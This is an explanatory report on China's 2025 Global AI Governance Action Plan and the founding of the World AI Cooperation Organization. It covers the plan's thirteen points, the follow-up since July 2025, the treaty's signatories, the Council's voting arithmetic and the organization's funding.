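# China's Global AI Governance Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

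## What did China propose in July 2025, and what led up to it?

The Global AI Governance Action Plan is a non-binding, thirteen-point document on how countries should develop artificial intelligence (AI) and manage its risks together. China released it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, at a conference its government hosts. On the same day, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, made a separate proposal for a new intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding treaty on 16 July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

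### The conference and Li Qiang's speech

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is part trade fair and part policy forum, and Shanghai has hosted it since 2018. According to Thome's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), it grew out of domestic industrial policy, after the central government issued its first dedicated AI strategy in 2017 and the city wanted a venue to draw companies and researchers from around the world. Diplomacy became more prominent in 2024, when the organizers paired the fair with a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance and the premier came to open it. Nobody of that rank had attended before, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the newsletter of a Beijing AI safety consultancy. By 2025 ten state bodies were hosting the event jointly, including the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the internet regulator and the Shanghai city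 government, as the Chinese news site Huanqiu reported in *共绘全球人工智能发展蓝图* (2025). More than 800 companies exhibited that year.

The government did not publish the full text of Li's speech, so the record consists of official summaries, news reports and attendees' notes. Li said that finding a balance between development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society", as translated in Sobhan's *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (2025). The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, and English accounts of the speech use both. The risks he had in mind included machine hallucinations, deepfakes and the proliferation of AI, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Li also said that AI must remain a tool under human control, according to *Premier Li Qiang* (2025) from the state broadcaster CGTN.

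Li was sharper about who holds the technology, saying that key resources and capabilities were concentrated in a few countries and companies, and that monopoly, controls and restrictions would turn AI into an "exclusive game" (The National, *China proposes global AI co-operation organisation*, 2025). He did not name the United States, but Goh's Reuters report, *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation* (2025), took him to mean Washington, which restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and had published its own AI plan three days earlier. Li's complaints about a short supply of chips and limits on the exchange of talent strongly support that reading.

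By contrast, he said China would share its development experience and products with other countries, take part in joint research and open up more of its open-source technology. The offer was aimed mainly at the "Global South", a loose term for developing, emerging and lower-income countries that has no membership list. China uses it for countries it wants to represent as well as talk to.

Concordia AI, whose staff attended the ceremony, found Li's main messages on capacity building, safety and cooperation very similar to those in his 2024 speech. The new part was the proposal for an organization.

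### Who issued the Action Plan

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun listed the speech, the Action Plan and the WAICO proposal as separate outcomes of the conference, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry's English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) does not mention WAICO. The only new governance bodies it names are two that the United Nations (UN) was then negotiating.

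The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) lists the plan alongside several other launches from the opening ceremony, including an open-source cooperation initiative, a disaster-warning system called MAZU and a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. The Center can be confused with WAICO because it has a similar remit of capacity building and policy coordination, but the two are separate bodies.

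The plan's authorship is not entirely clear. According to the foreign ministry's introductory note, the conference "published" the plan. China Daily wrote that the conference "adopted" it, which in diplomacy usually implies agreement among the participants. Huanqiu credited the release to the foreign ministry. The text is written in the first person plural ("we hereby put forward") but doesn't identify who "we" are. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu thanked "all countries" for contributing to the plan's adoption but did not name any of them in his remarks, which the ministry published in full as Ma (2025), *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*.

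The plan is probably a Chinese government document issued under a conference's name. The foreign ministry co-hosted the conference, put the text online and spoke for it afterwards, and Guo described it as a contribution of China's wisdom. The plan has no list of signatories, and none of the official accounts identifies a foreign government that endorsed it. Representatives of more than 40 countries and international organizations came to the opening ceremony, but their attendance doesn't show that they endorsed the plan. Concordia AI considered the plan's impact uncertain, partly because it was issued under the WAIC name rather than directly by the central government, and because no public body had the job of carrying it out.

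### WAICO as officials described it in 2025

Most of what China disclosed about the organization came from Ma, who spoke that afternoon to a roundtable of representatives from more than 30 countries. Goh lists Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany among them. Ma named three goals for WAICO. First, it would promote practical cooperation on innovation by matching supply with demand and removing barriers to the movement of "production factors" (inputs such as labor and capital) across borders. Second, it would help countries of the Global South build their own AI capabilities. Third, it would bring countries' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards closer together, so that a widely accepted global framework could gradually form.

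Ma did not rank these goals, which involve quite different jobs. An organization that did only the first would resemble a marketplace, which would appeal to a country with AI products to sell. The second is the work of a development agency. The third would have WAICO set rules and standards, and governments would probably look much harder at who controls such a body.

He also left the organization's location open, saying that China was "currently considering" Shanghai to make use of the city's head start in the field. Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), which relied on unnamed sources, likewise called the choice tentative and added that China was ready to discuss the arrangements with countries willing to join. There was no charter, list of members or timetable. Concordia AI concluded from the word "tentatively" that planning was at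 an early stage, and Ma's invitation to other countries to join the preparatory work also suggests this. In May 2026, two months before the signing, Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, still found WAICO's functions and operations unclear.

### From a statement of principles to an organization

The Action Plan and WAICO both grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit on China's overseas infrastructure program. Within days, China's ambassador sent it to the UN Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, which the United Nations circulated. *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), as published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, already contains most of what Li said in Shanghai. In it, China holds that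 every state, whatever its size or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI, and that AI must always remain under human control. China also opposes technological monopolies, "exclusive groups" that obstruct others, and "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for sanctions and export controls. An early form of the idea for WAICO appears in the last paragraph, where China supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI.

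China issued the Initiative on its own, but its next step had broad support. On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI by consensus, with American backing. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) reports that it had more than 140 sponsors. The United States had led the UN's first resolution on AI, also non-binding, in March of that year, and China had co-sponsored it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary because the American one was more general and the Chinese one focused on capacity building.

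Two terms that recur throughout Chinese AI diplomacy get their content from the UN General Assembly's resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The "AI divide" is the gap between countries that can build and use advanced AI and those that cannot. Member states noted in the resolution that this gap was widening and attributed it partly to a lack of infrastructure, connectivity and skills. "Capacity building", the proposed remedy, is help that lets a country develop, use and regulate AI for itself. The Assembly's examples include training courses, technical assistance, policy exchanges, joint research laboratories and technology transfer. Technology was to be transferred only "on mutually agreed terms", however, so its owner can refuse. The resolution covers only civilian AI, whereas Xi had asked major countries in his Initiative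 to be prudent with military AI. The Action Plan does not cover military use either.

Although the resolution passed by consensus, China and the United States still disagreed about trade. The resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, and on the day it passed, Fu used that standard to criticize a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing.

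Three days later WAIC opened in Shanghai with Li Qiang present, and the conference issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. The Declaration was meant to extend and implement the principles of the 2023 Initiative, according to Cai (2024) in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) added practical detail on cooperation platforms for technology transfer, a fair distribution of AI infrastructure, shared high-quality datasets, and the use of AI in industries such as manufacturing, logistics and mining. Under the Declaration, the UN should be the "main channel" of AI governance. Much of this reappeared in the Action Plan a year later. The authorship of both documents is uncertain. Thome refers to the Declaration's "signatories", but the published text lists none. Chen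 Jining, the city's Communist Party secretary, released the Declaration, according to TechNode's *Shanghai authorities call for reviewable and trustworthy AI tech* (2024).

China accepted different wording when it needed other countries' votes. The UN resolution repeatedly uses the phrase "human rights", which does not appear in the Initiative, the Shanghai Declaration or the Action Plan. The resolution also does not mention national sovereignty, a principle of both the Initiative and the Action Plan.

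In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital cooperation annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. Its section on AI, which the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reproduces in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, includes commitments to help developing countries and to create two bodies within the UN. These were an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to assess the evidence on risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other interested parties would meet. The Action Plan included a point supporting both bodies a month before the General Assembly created them on 26 August 2025. The Dialogue, which was not designed to write rules, is a forum for discussion that produces summaries by its co-chairs, as Global Partners Digital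 explains in *UN AI Governance*.

At the same September gathering, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. It is easy to confuse with the 2025 plan, but it lists ten Chinese undertakings, while the 2025 plan is an appeal to all parties. The most concrete item in Wang (2024), *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, is a promise of ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. China had already held a first workshop in Shanghai with the UN Secretariat, and nearly 40 countries took part.

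Wang also proposed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal caucus of countries with a shared interest. The group first met in New York on 3 December 2024, with China and Zambia as co-chairs, and gave China a standing forum on the subject between the yearly conferences. Representatives of more than 80 other countries attended the meeting, including the United States, Britain and France, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. The group did not yet exist when the July resolution was tabled, though Basu credits the group with tabling it. UN Web TV's *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* presents the meeting as a follow-up to that resolution. Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* is more skeptical, describing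 the "fairness and inclusiveness" and "multilateralism" in Fu's opening remarks as terms that China uses to promote state-centered regulation over norms that stress individual rights or Western leadership.

WAICO departed from this path in one respect, because it would be separate from the UN. At the UN in September 2024, Wang had called for a governance mechanism for all countries within the UN framework, much as the Initiative had. Ten months later Ma described an organization with its headquarters in China and voluntary membership, which would support the UN as the main channel and "complement" its efforts. The two positions can be reconciled, since the UN panel and the Dialogue were going ahead anyway. But a separate organization gives its founder far more say over the agenda, staff and pace than a body that needs the consent of 193 states, and Ma did not explain why the existing channels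 were not enough.

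## What do the thirteen points ask for, and what has been done about them?

The official English text of the Action Plan is about 1,500 words long. It begins with six principles: AI should do good and serve humanity, national sovereignty deserves respect, AI should support development goals, it should be safe and controllable, it should be fair and inclusive, and countries should cooperate openly. China then appeals to "all parties" in thirteen numbered points. According to point 1, these parties include governments, companies, research institutions and individual citizens.

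The English and Chinese versions differ slightly. In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, AI is "an international public good". In a translation of the Chinese by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, AI "can also serve as" one. Economists use "public good" for things like street lighting, which everyone can use whether or not they pay. Many of the most advanced AI models are commercial products, so the Chinese wording is closer to the facts.

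### Development, infrastructure and data

Points 1, 2, 3 and 9 are about getting AI built and used. Point 1 is a general appeal to build digital infrastructure and spread AI in support of the UN's development goals for 2030. In point 2, China proposes international platforms for scientific cooperation and work to "reduce and remove technology barriers". China doesn't name the barriers, but given Li Qiang's complaints about restrictions, American limits on chip sales are the obvious candidate. Point 2 also mentions "AI Plus", China's domestic program for bringing AI into every industry, and point 3 extends the idea abroad, listing sectors from manufacturing to poverty relief.

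Point 9, on the public sector, is more specific. Governments would lead in using AI for health care, education and transport, regularly assess the safety of those systems, and "strictly enforce" data and privacy protection. Liu (2025), in *A new paradigm*, argues that public agencies would help form and spread governance standards by example. This is plausible because a ministry that buys AI can write safety requirements into its contracts, although point 9 does not mention procurement.

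Points 4 to 7 deal with what AI needs to work. Point 4 covers clean power, networks, data centers and a unified standard for computing power, along with help for the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". In point 5, China calls for cross-border open-source communities that share technical documentation. It also calls for a compliance system and safety guidelines for those communities, and limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources without specifying who decides what is sensitive. By late October 2026 China had new AI export controls of its own, although Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter judged that they did not mean the end of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

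Point 6 calls for joint datasets, raises the possibility of a global data-sharing platform, and commits to protecting privacy and removing bias. China wants data flows to be "lawful, orderly and free", a phrase that could be used to support either tight or loose data rules. Point 7 proposes joint standards for AI's energy and water efficiency, along with low-power chips and efficient algorithms. Liang (2025), in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, considers this one of the plan's original ideas.

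### Standards and safety

In point 8, China backs existing standards bodies, including the ITU and the International Organization for Standardization, and wants industry to help them work faster. Liu sees this as a safeguard against a race to replace old systems with new ones.

Point 10, on safety, is the most detailed. Its first step is timely risk assessment, followed by measures targeted at the risks found, with the aim of building a safety framework that countries widely recognize. Several tools would support this:

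- **Categorized and tiered management** means sorting AI systems by type and level of risk, so that riskier ones face stricter rules. Liu contrasts this with "traditional one-size-fits-all regulations", but the European Union's AI Act already has risk tiers.
- **Testing and evaluation** would check systems for risks. The plan does not specify which risks to test for or what counts as a pass.
- **Information sharing and emergency response** would let countries warn each other about threats and react to incidents. Concordia AI summarizes this as a global framework for "threat information sharing", which is firmer than the official English.
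- **Interpretability** is the ability to work out why a model produced a given output. China wants more research spending on this, as well as on transparency and safety.
- **Traceability** usually means keeping records that link an AI service's output to its provider, so that investigators can follow up misuse. China proposes only to "explore" it.

Point 10 also covers the security of personal information and training data, as the double meaning of *anquan* allows.

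Point 12 contains a related proposal for "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under mutual recognition, a country accepts another country's test results instead of repeating the tests. This would save money and help governments that have no testing laboratories. It would also require agreed test methods, trust in foreign evaluators and a way to handle disputed results, none of which the plan covers. China lists the idea among ways for leading AI countries to help developing ones, so it is not clearly an offer of mutual recognition to the United States or Europe.

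The plan sets no capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. It also sets no red lines, meaning behaviors or uses that every country would rule out, and does not require developers to test a model before release or to report accidents. The plan could have drawn on work presented in Shanghai the same week. Concordia AI reports that leading Chinese and Western scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" calling for verifiable red lines and safety assurances from developers. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, published a risk framework with red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication, and tested 18 large models for signs of crossing them.

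The drafters probably left this out because they were writing for developing countries, few of which have companies building the most powerful models. China's official language has since changed somewhat. In July 2026, Xi called for constant refinement of "measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). The Action Plan covers that danger only with the general word "controllability".

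### The UN, capacity building and participation

In point 11, China backs the Global Digital Compact, the UN's role as the "main channel" for AI governance, and the early launch of the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI.

Point 12 is the only one addressed to a particular group of countries, the "leading countries in AI". China encourages them to build infrastructure and laboratories with developing countries, run training programs, create shared datasets and hold events that match suppliers of AI with buyers. It also calls for special attention to the "rights and interests of women and children".

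Point 13 has "multi-stakeholder" in its title, a term from internet governance for arrangements in which companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments. The plan provides only for dialogue and exchange, with companies learning from each other and think tanks hosting forums. It gives nobody outside government a vote or a right to review decisions.

### How far the plan commits anyone

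The plan's commitments are very weak. Its usual wording is "we need to", which appears more than two dozen times, followed by verbs such as "promote", "explore" and "support". The plan has no budget, deadline, numerical target or procedure for checking compliance. The only future date in it is in the name of the UN's 2030 Agenda. Its strongest verb is "strictly enforce", but it does not specify who would do the enforcing.

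Liang presents the plan as a move from "shared values into shared actions" and supports this partly with word counts, such as 20 uses of "global" and 16 of "international". These counts show what the drafters wanted to emphasize, but not that anyone has agreed to act. Liang also describes the existing international consensus on AI governance as fragile, weakly binding and unevenly implemented, and the plan has no mechanism to change this.

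Even a non-binding text can supply wording for later agreements, give other governments something to quote when they ask China for help, and show Chinese ministries and companies which projects the leadership favors. China quickly sought a wider audience for the plan. On 30 July 2025, its UN representative sent it to the Secretary-General in a letter that the UN circulated as a General Assembly document (United Nations, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*, 2025). Circulation puts the text on the UN's record but does not imply that other members approve of it.

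Critics of China's approach take such texts seriously for this reason. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026), Yaqiu Wang calls China's policy documents "platitude-filled" but "not harmless", because she sees them as part of a long effort to normalize state-centered governance.

### The dispute over sovereignty and human rights

Sovereignty is the second of the plan's six principles. In point 11, China also calls for global digital governance based on international law and respect for "national sovereignty and developmental differences". Unlike China's 2024 UN resolution, the plan does not use the phrase "human rights".

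Yaqiu Wang makes the most direct criticism of the text. She acknowledges that China calls for privacy protection, but notes that the plan does not cover access to information or freedom of expression, the rights most at stake when governments control what AI systems can tell people. Two other critics criticize Chinese diplomacy more broadly. Basu argues that China sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control rather than protect individual liberties. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, commented on WAICO's launch. He said China's multilateralism rests on "cyber sovereignty", by which he meant a model of digital governance that international human rights law does not effectively constrain.

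The Chinese case starts from development. Liang argues that AI governance should connect countries with different needs and must not become a tool of rivalry. Liu presents the plan as an expression of the "right to development" and a corrective to Western-dominated thinking. Neither discusses sovereignty or free expression. Yao (2026) gives a fuller defense in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report by a Fudan University center. China launched the center at the same conference as the Action Plan. Yao argues that each country should choose its own development path and governance model, and that help should not depend on a country's political system or values.

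The plan's text partly supports this side. Points 6, 9 and 10 mention privacy or personal data, and points 6 and 8 mention bias. Point 11 also refers to international law, which includes the human rights treaties that a country has joined.

Yao is defending a government's freedom from pressure by other governments, which is a reasonable concern for a small country that depends on foreign technology. But the critics are asking what protects citizens from their own government, and a principle that lets each state choose its own rules doesn't guarantee that protection. For example, a privacy rule can stop a company from misusing personal data while leaving the police free to collect it.

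The critics' best evidence comes from Chinese practice. Yaqiu Wang explains that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion. She also cites China Media Project research on a Ugandan chatbot built on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The researchers found that the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred narratives about China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Yao presents what appears to be the same project, a model covering 31 Ugandan languages, as a success for local autonomy. Both descriptions could be accurate. Local developers can modify an open-weight model, but Yaqiu Wang reports that some companies tried to remove political bias from a DeepSeek model and failed, while others didn't try.

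### What has happened since July 2025

Point 11 has the clearest results. The UN scientific panel, which has 40 experts, and the UN Global Dialogue now both exist. Yao reports that the Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026 and discussed the panel's preliminary findings, with more detailed assessments to follow. China can take only part of the credit, because UN members had already committed in 2024 to creating both bodies.

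The most prominent item under point 12 is still a promise, which Xi made at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. He said China would provide developing countries with 5,000 "opportunities in AI training and seminar programs" over five years, but did not say how long the courses would last or who would qualify. China's earlier workshops were small. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports 37 participants from 35 countries at the second one, in May 2025, and Yao reports 38 from 21 countries at the third, that October. China would need to hold about 26 workshops of that size a year to provide 5,000 places in five years.

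That would be a large increase for the foreign ministry's program, but 5,000 places is small compared with some company schemes. Yao notes that Huawei alone agreed with Peru's government to train 20,000 young people. Some expansion had begun before Xi spoke. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led body, reports that China had launched more courses for Southeast Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries since the start of the year.

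Some caution is warranted because Wang Yi had earlier promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, and the numbered workshop series had reached only its third by October. Other seminars may have counted toward the ten.

Xi also promised AI application cooperation centers with six groups of countries: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African Union, BRICS (a group of large emerging economies), the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and CELAC (a group of Latin American and Caribbean states). Some of this work was already under way. Basu dates a China-BRICS center in Shanghai to January 2025, six months before the Action Plan, and Yao reports that a China-Shanghai Cooperation Organization forum had released a plan for another center.

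Xi's third promise was to enable 30 countries to use the MAZU disaster-warning system. By April 2026, according to Yao, China had deployed the system in seven countries, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, and supported cloud-based applications in more than 40. China had therefore met the target before Xi announced it if cloud access counts as use, but had 23 countries to go if he meant full deployment. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited MAZU as an example of a project that could bring benefits soon, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026).

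Companies have done much of the work that fits points 4 and 5. Alibaba had released more than 400 Qwen models by February 2026, and users had downloaded them over a billion times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Singapore's national AI program built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen, replacing one from the American company Meta. Tencent announced an investment of more than $150 million in a cloud computing region in Saudi Arabia. Yao lists these as progress since the Action Plan, but the companies had commercial reasons to expand abroad and were releasing open models before July 2025. The plan may have encouraged them, but the examples don't show that it changed what they did.

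On safety, China has acted mostly at home. In September 2025 a national standards committee added risk grading to its safety guidance, which corresponds to the tiered management in point 10, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that China also produced an emergency response standard for AI and added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. Chinese developers' safety commitments remain voluntary, and DeepSeek did not join the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

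The international parts of point 10 have moved more slowly. Yao reports that ministers from China and ASEAN agreed only to promote the launch of a joint AI Safety Network, which would cover model testing, deepfake detection and emergency coordination. Mutual recognition of safety tests also seems to be at an early stage. In March 2026, eight months after the Action Plan, the chair of a Chinese standards group was still calling for work to explore how such recognition might operate, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

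China followed up the plan most directly with two more plans, both released on 17 July 2026. One was the Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development, which the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued with other departments. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists its eight initiatives, which cover data, computing power, open source, industrial applications, talent, standards, safety governance and "AI for the common good". The plan also covers the development of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, according to Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026).

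The second plan is about AI ethics, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guided its drafting. It covers tiered risk controls and ethical oversight throughout an AI system's life, and countries are to act "in light of their national conditions". Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the ministry's next steps include promoting privacy and bias-reduction technology and protecting women, children, older people and disabled people.

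These plans partly address a weakness that Concordia AI identified in 2025, when no public body was responsible for carrying out the Action Plan. Two powerful ministries are now involved, and the industry ministry has said it will work with international organizations on the ethics plan. But much of the content is not new. The new safety initiative, as the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance describes it, repeats the last sentence of point 10 almost word for word, including its "open platforms" for sharing best practices. The official summaries of the two plans mention no budgets or deadlines.

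The cooperation plan also doesn't name an international body to carry out its eight initiatives. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) nevertheless calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", referring to WAICO.

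## How is the World AI Cooperation Organization set up, and is it operating?

In early December 2026, WAICO had a founding treaty and 38 signatories but was probably not yet operating. The treaty, the WAICO Agreement, takes effect only after three countries ratify it. China and Russia had formally consented, and there was no public sign that a third country had.

### From proposal to treaty

Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, but it had no charter ready to sign until almost a year later. Xi promoted the idea on 1 November 2025 at the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, in Gyeongju, South Korea, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 17 June 2026, Chinese officials said at a press conference that they were speeding up WAICO's establishment, as CGTN (2026) reported. The press conference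 was about a white paper on reforming global governance, so WAICO was by then part of a much broader Chinese program.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the treaty in Shanghai on 16 July. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day Xi announced WAICO's establishment at the World AI Conference and called it "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

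Eight more countries signed the agreement within about two weeks. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the other six signed through their diplomats in China.

The latest official count is 38. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave that figure on 9 November 2026 but did not name the newest country, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). The other 37 appear in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which counts Russia as part of Asia:

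| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
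| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

None of the 37 belongs to the European Union or the G7 group of rich democracies. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's land and people. The population share is too high, since recent national figures add up to about 3.3 billion people, or roughly 40 percent of the world total. China accounts for more than two-fifths of those people.

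### Signatories are not yet members

It is premature to call these countries members, as many accounts do. A country that signs a treaty subject to ratification has only shown that it intends to join. It should avoid undermining the treaty in the meantime, but it owes no dues and has no vote until it ratifies and the treaty is in force. China's own conduct supports this reading, because its legislature would have had no reason to ratify in November if the July signature had been enough. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) nonetheless says that signing made the 29 countries "founding members". Guo used the same term for all 38, and SESEC's list is titled "37 Member States".

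SESEC also describes the eight later countries as "acceding", although according to the Chinese reports they signed. Accession lets a country that did not sign join in one step. If the eight had acceded in July, they would have been further along in joining than China was at the time.

Some headlines were also premature. Under the headline *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, Stan (2026) reported more accurately that 29 countries had signed a treaty to establish an organization.

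### What WAICO is for

China's official account describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the main articles of the treaty. Article 2 has four purposes:

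- developing human-centered AI that is available to everyone
- expanding international cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment"
- narrowing the AI divide by making AI technologies and services more accessible
- dealing with AI's risks collectively and promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI

Article 2's wording about a non-discriminatory environment may matter in trade disputes. China's UN ambassador used very similar language from the 2024 UN resolution to criticize American investment restrictions, and Article 2 would give China another text to cite.

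Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and sets out its functions. Three closely resemble Ma Zhaoxu's 2025 goals: matching supply with demand, building capacity, and aligning members' strategies, rules and standards. WAICO would also encourage joint research and open-source development, promote global AI governance in line with the UN's work, and cooperate with other international organizations.

Officials seem to want to start with the less contentious work. SESEC lists WAICO's three priorities as capacity building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN. In November, Guo likewise said the organization would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. Article 3 includes common technical standards, but they are not among these priorities, perhaps because agreeing on them would take much longer than running training courses.

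The civilian limit will be hard to apply because the same model can translate medical advice and military orders, and a country that receives computing equipment for its universities may also put it to military use. WAICO could decline to run a military project, but Article 3 doesn't give it a way to check how members later use civilian help.

### What WAICO could require of a member

Article 3 gives WAICO no power to inspect an AI company, block the release of a model, fine a government or rule against it in a dispute. If members agreed on a safety standard and one of them ignored it, the others could complain, but Article 3 provides no means of enforcement. Members' clearest obligation is to pay their annual contributions.

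Magliveras sees more potential in WAICO, suggesting that it might produce legally binding rules ("hard law"), perhaps as binding principles and guidelines instead of a new treaty. He thinks UN bodies would then find it hard to exclude WAICO from their own discussions.

That is possible if members agree to be bound, but it seems unlikely. The functions in Article 3 are mostly about coordinating, sharing and building consensus. According to SESEC, WAICO is also committed to respecting national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". Many of its signatories would probably resist outside rules on how they govern AI at home.

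### The Council and how it votes

Article 5 provides for two organs, a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. At its annual plenary session, the Council elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras notes that there are no details on the chairperson's powers and expects the Council to settle them in its rules of procedure.

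The Council can also create subsidiary bodies and working groups, and grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organizations. Scientists, companies and civil society have no separate organ, although the Council could presumably create one as a subsidiary body.

Under Article 7, two-thirds of all members must attend for the Council to make decisions. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If every effort fails, a decision needs a two-thirds majority of the members "present and voting", which normally excludes those who abstain.

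The results for different sizes of membership are as follows, assuming that each member has one vote and nobody abstains:

| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed at minimum attendance | Votes needed if all members attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

If only 20 of the 29 members attended a meeting, 14 of them, slightly less than half the membership, could pass a decision. Magliveras puts the number at 13, but 13 out of 20 is only 65 percent, which is less than the required two-thirds. His figure would be correct if one of the 20 abstained, because two-thirds of 19 votes rounds up to 13. More abstentions would lower the number further.

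Magliveras also warns that if WAICO starts with three members, one vote in favor could be enough to make a decision. This too depends on an abstention. If two members attend and both vote, they must agree, because one vote would be only half. If one abstains, the other decides alone. The case is extreme, but a simple rule requiring a minimum number of votes in favor would prevent it.

China has no veto under this voting rule. If all 38 signatories became members and voted, any 13 of them could block a decision, so China would need 12 allies to stop something it opposed. Its influence is more likely to come from being the host, the founder and, potentially, the largest donor.

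### Money

Under Article 9, members pay annual contributions to WAICO, which can also accept money from governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, and earn "lawful revenue" from cooperative projects. Magliveras takes this last phrase to mean that WAICO could sell services to members and others.

The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort WAICO's purposes or functions. This safeguard will matter because one of WAICO's jobs is to connect buyers and sellers of AI, and a company could help fund WAICO in the hope that it will recommend the company's products. The Council would have to decide whether to accept such a gift, and some of its member governments might want their own companies to succeed.

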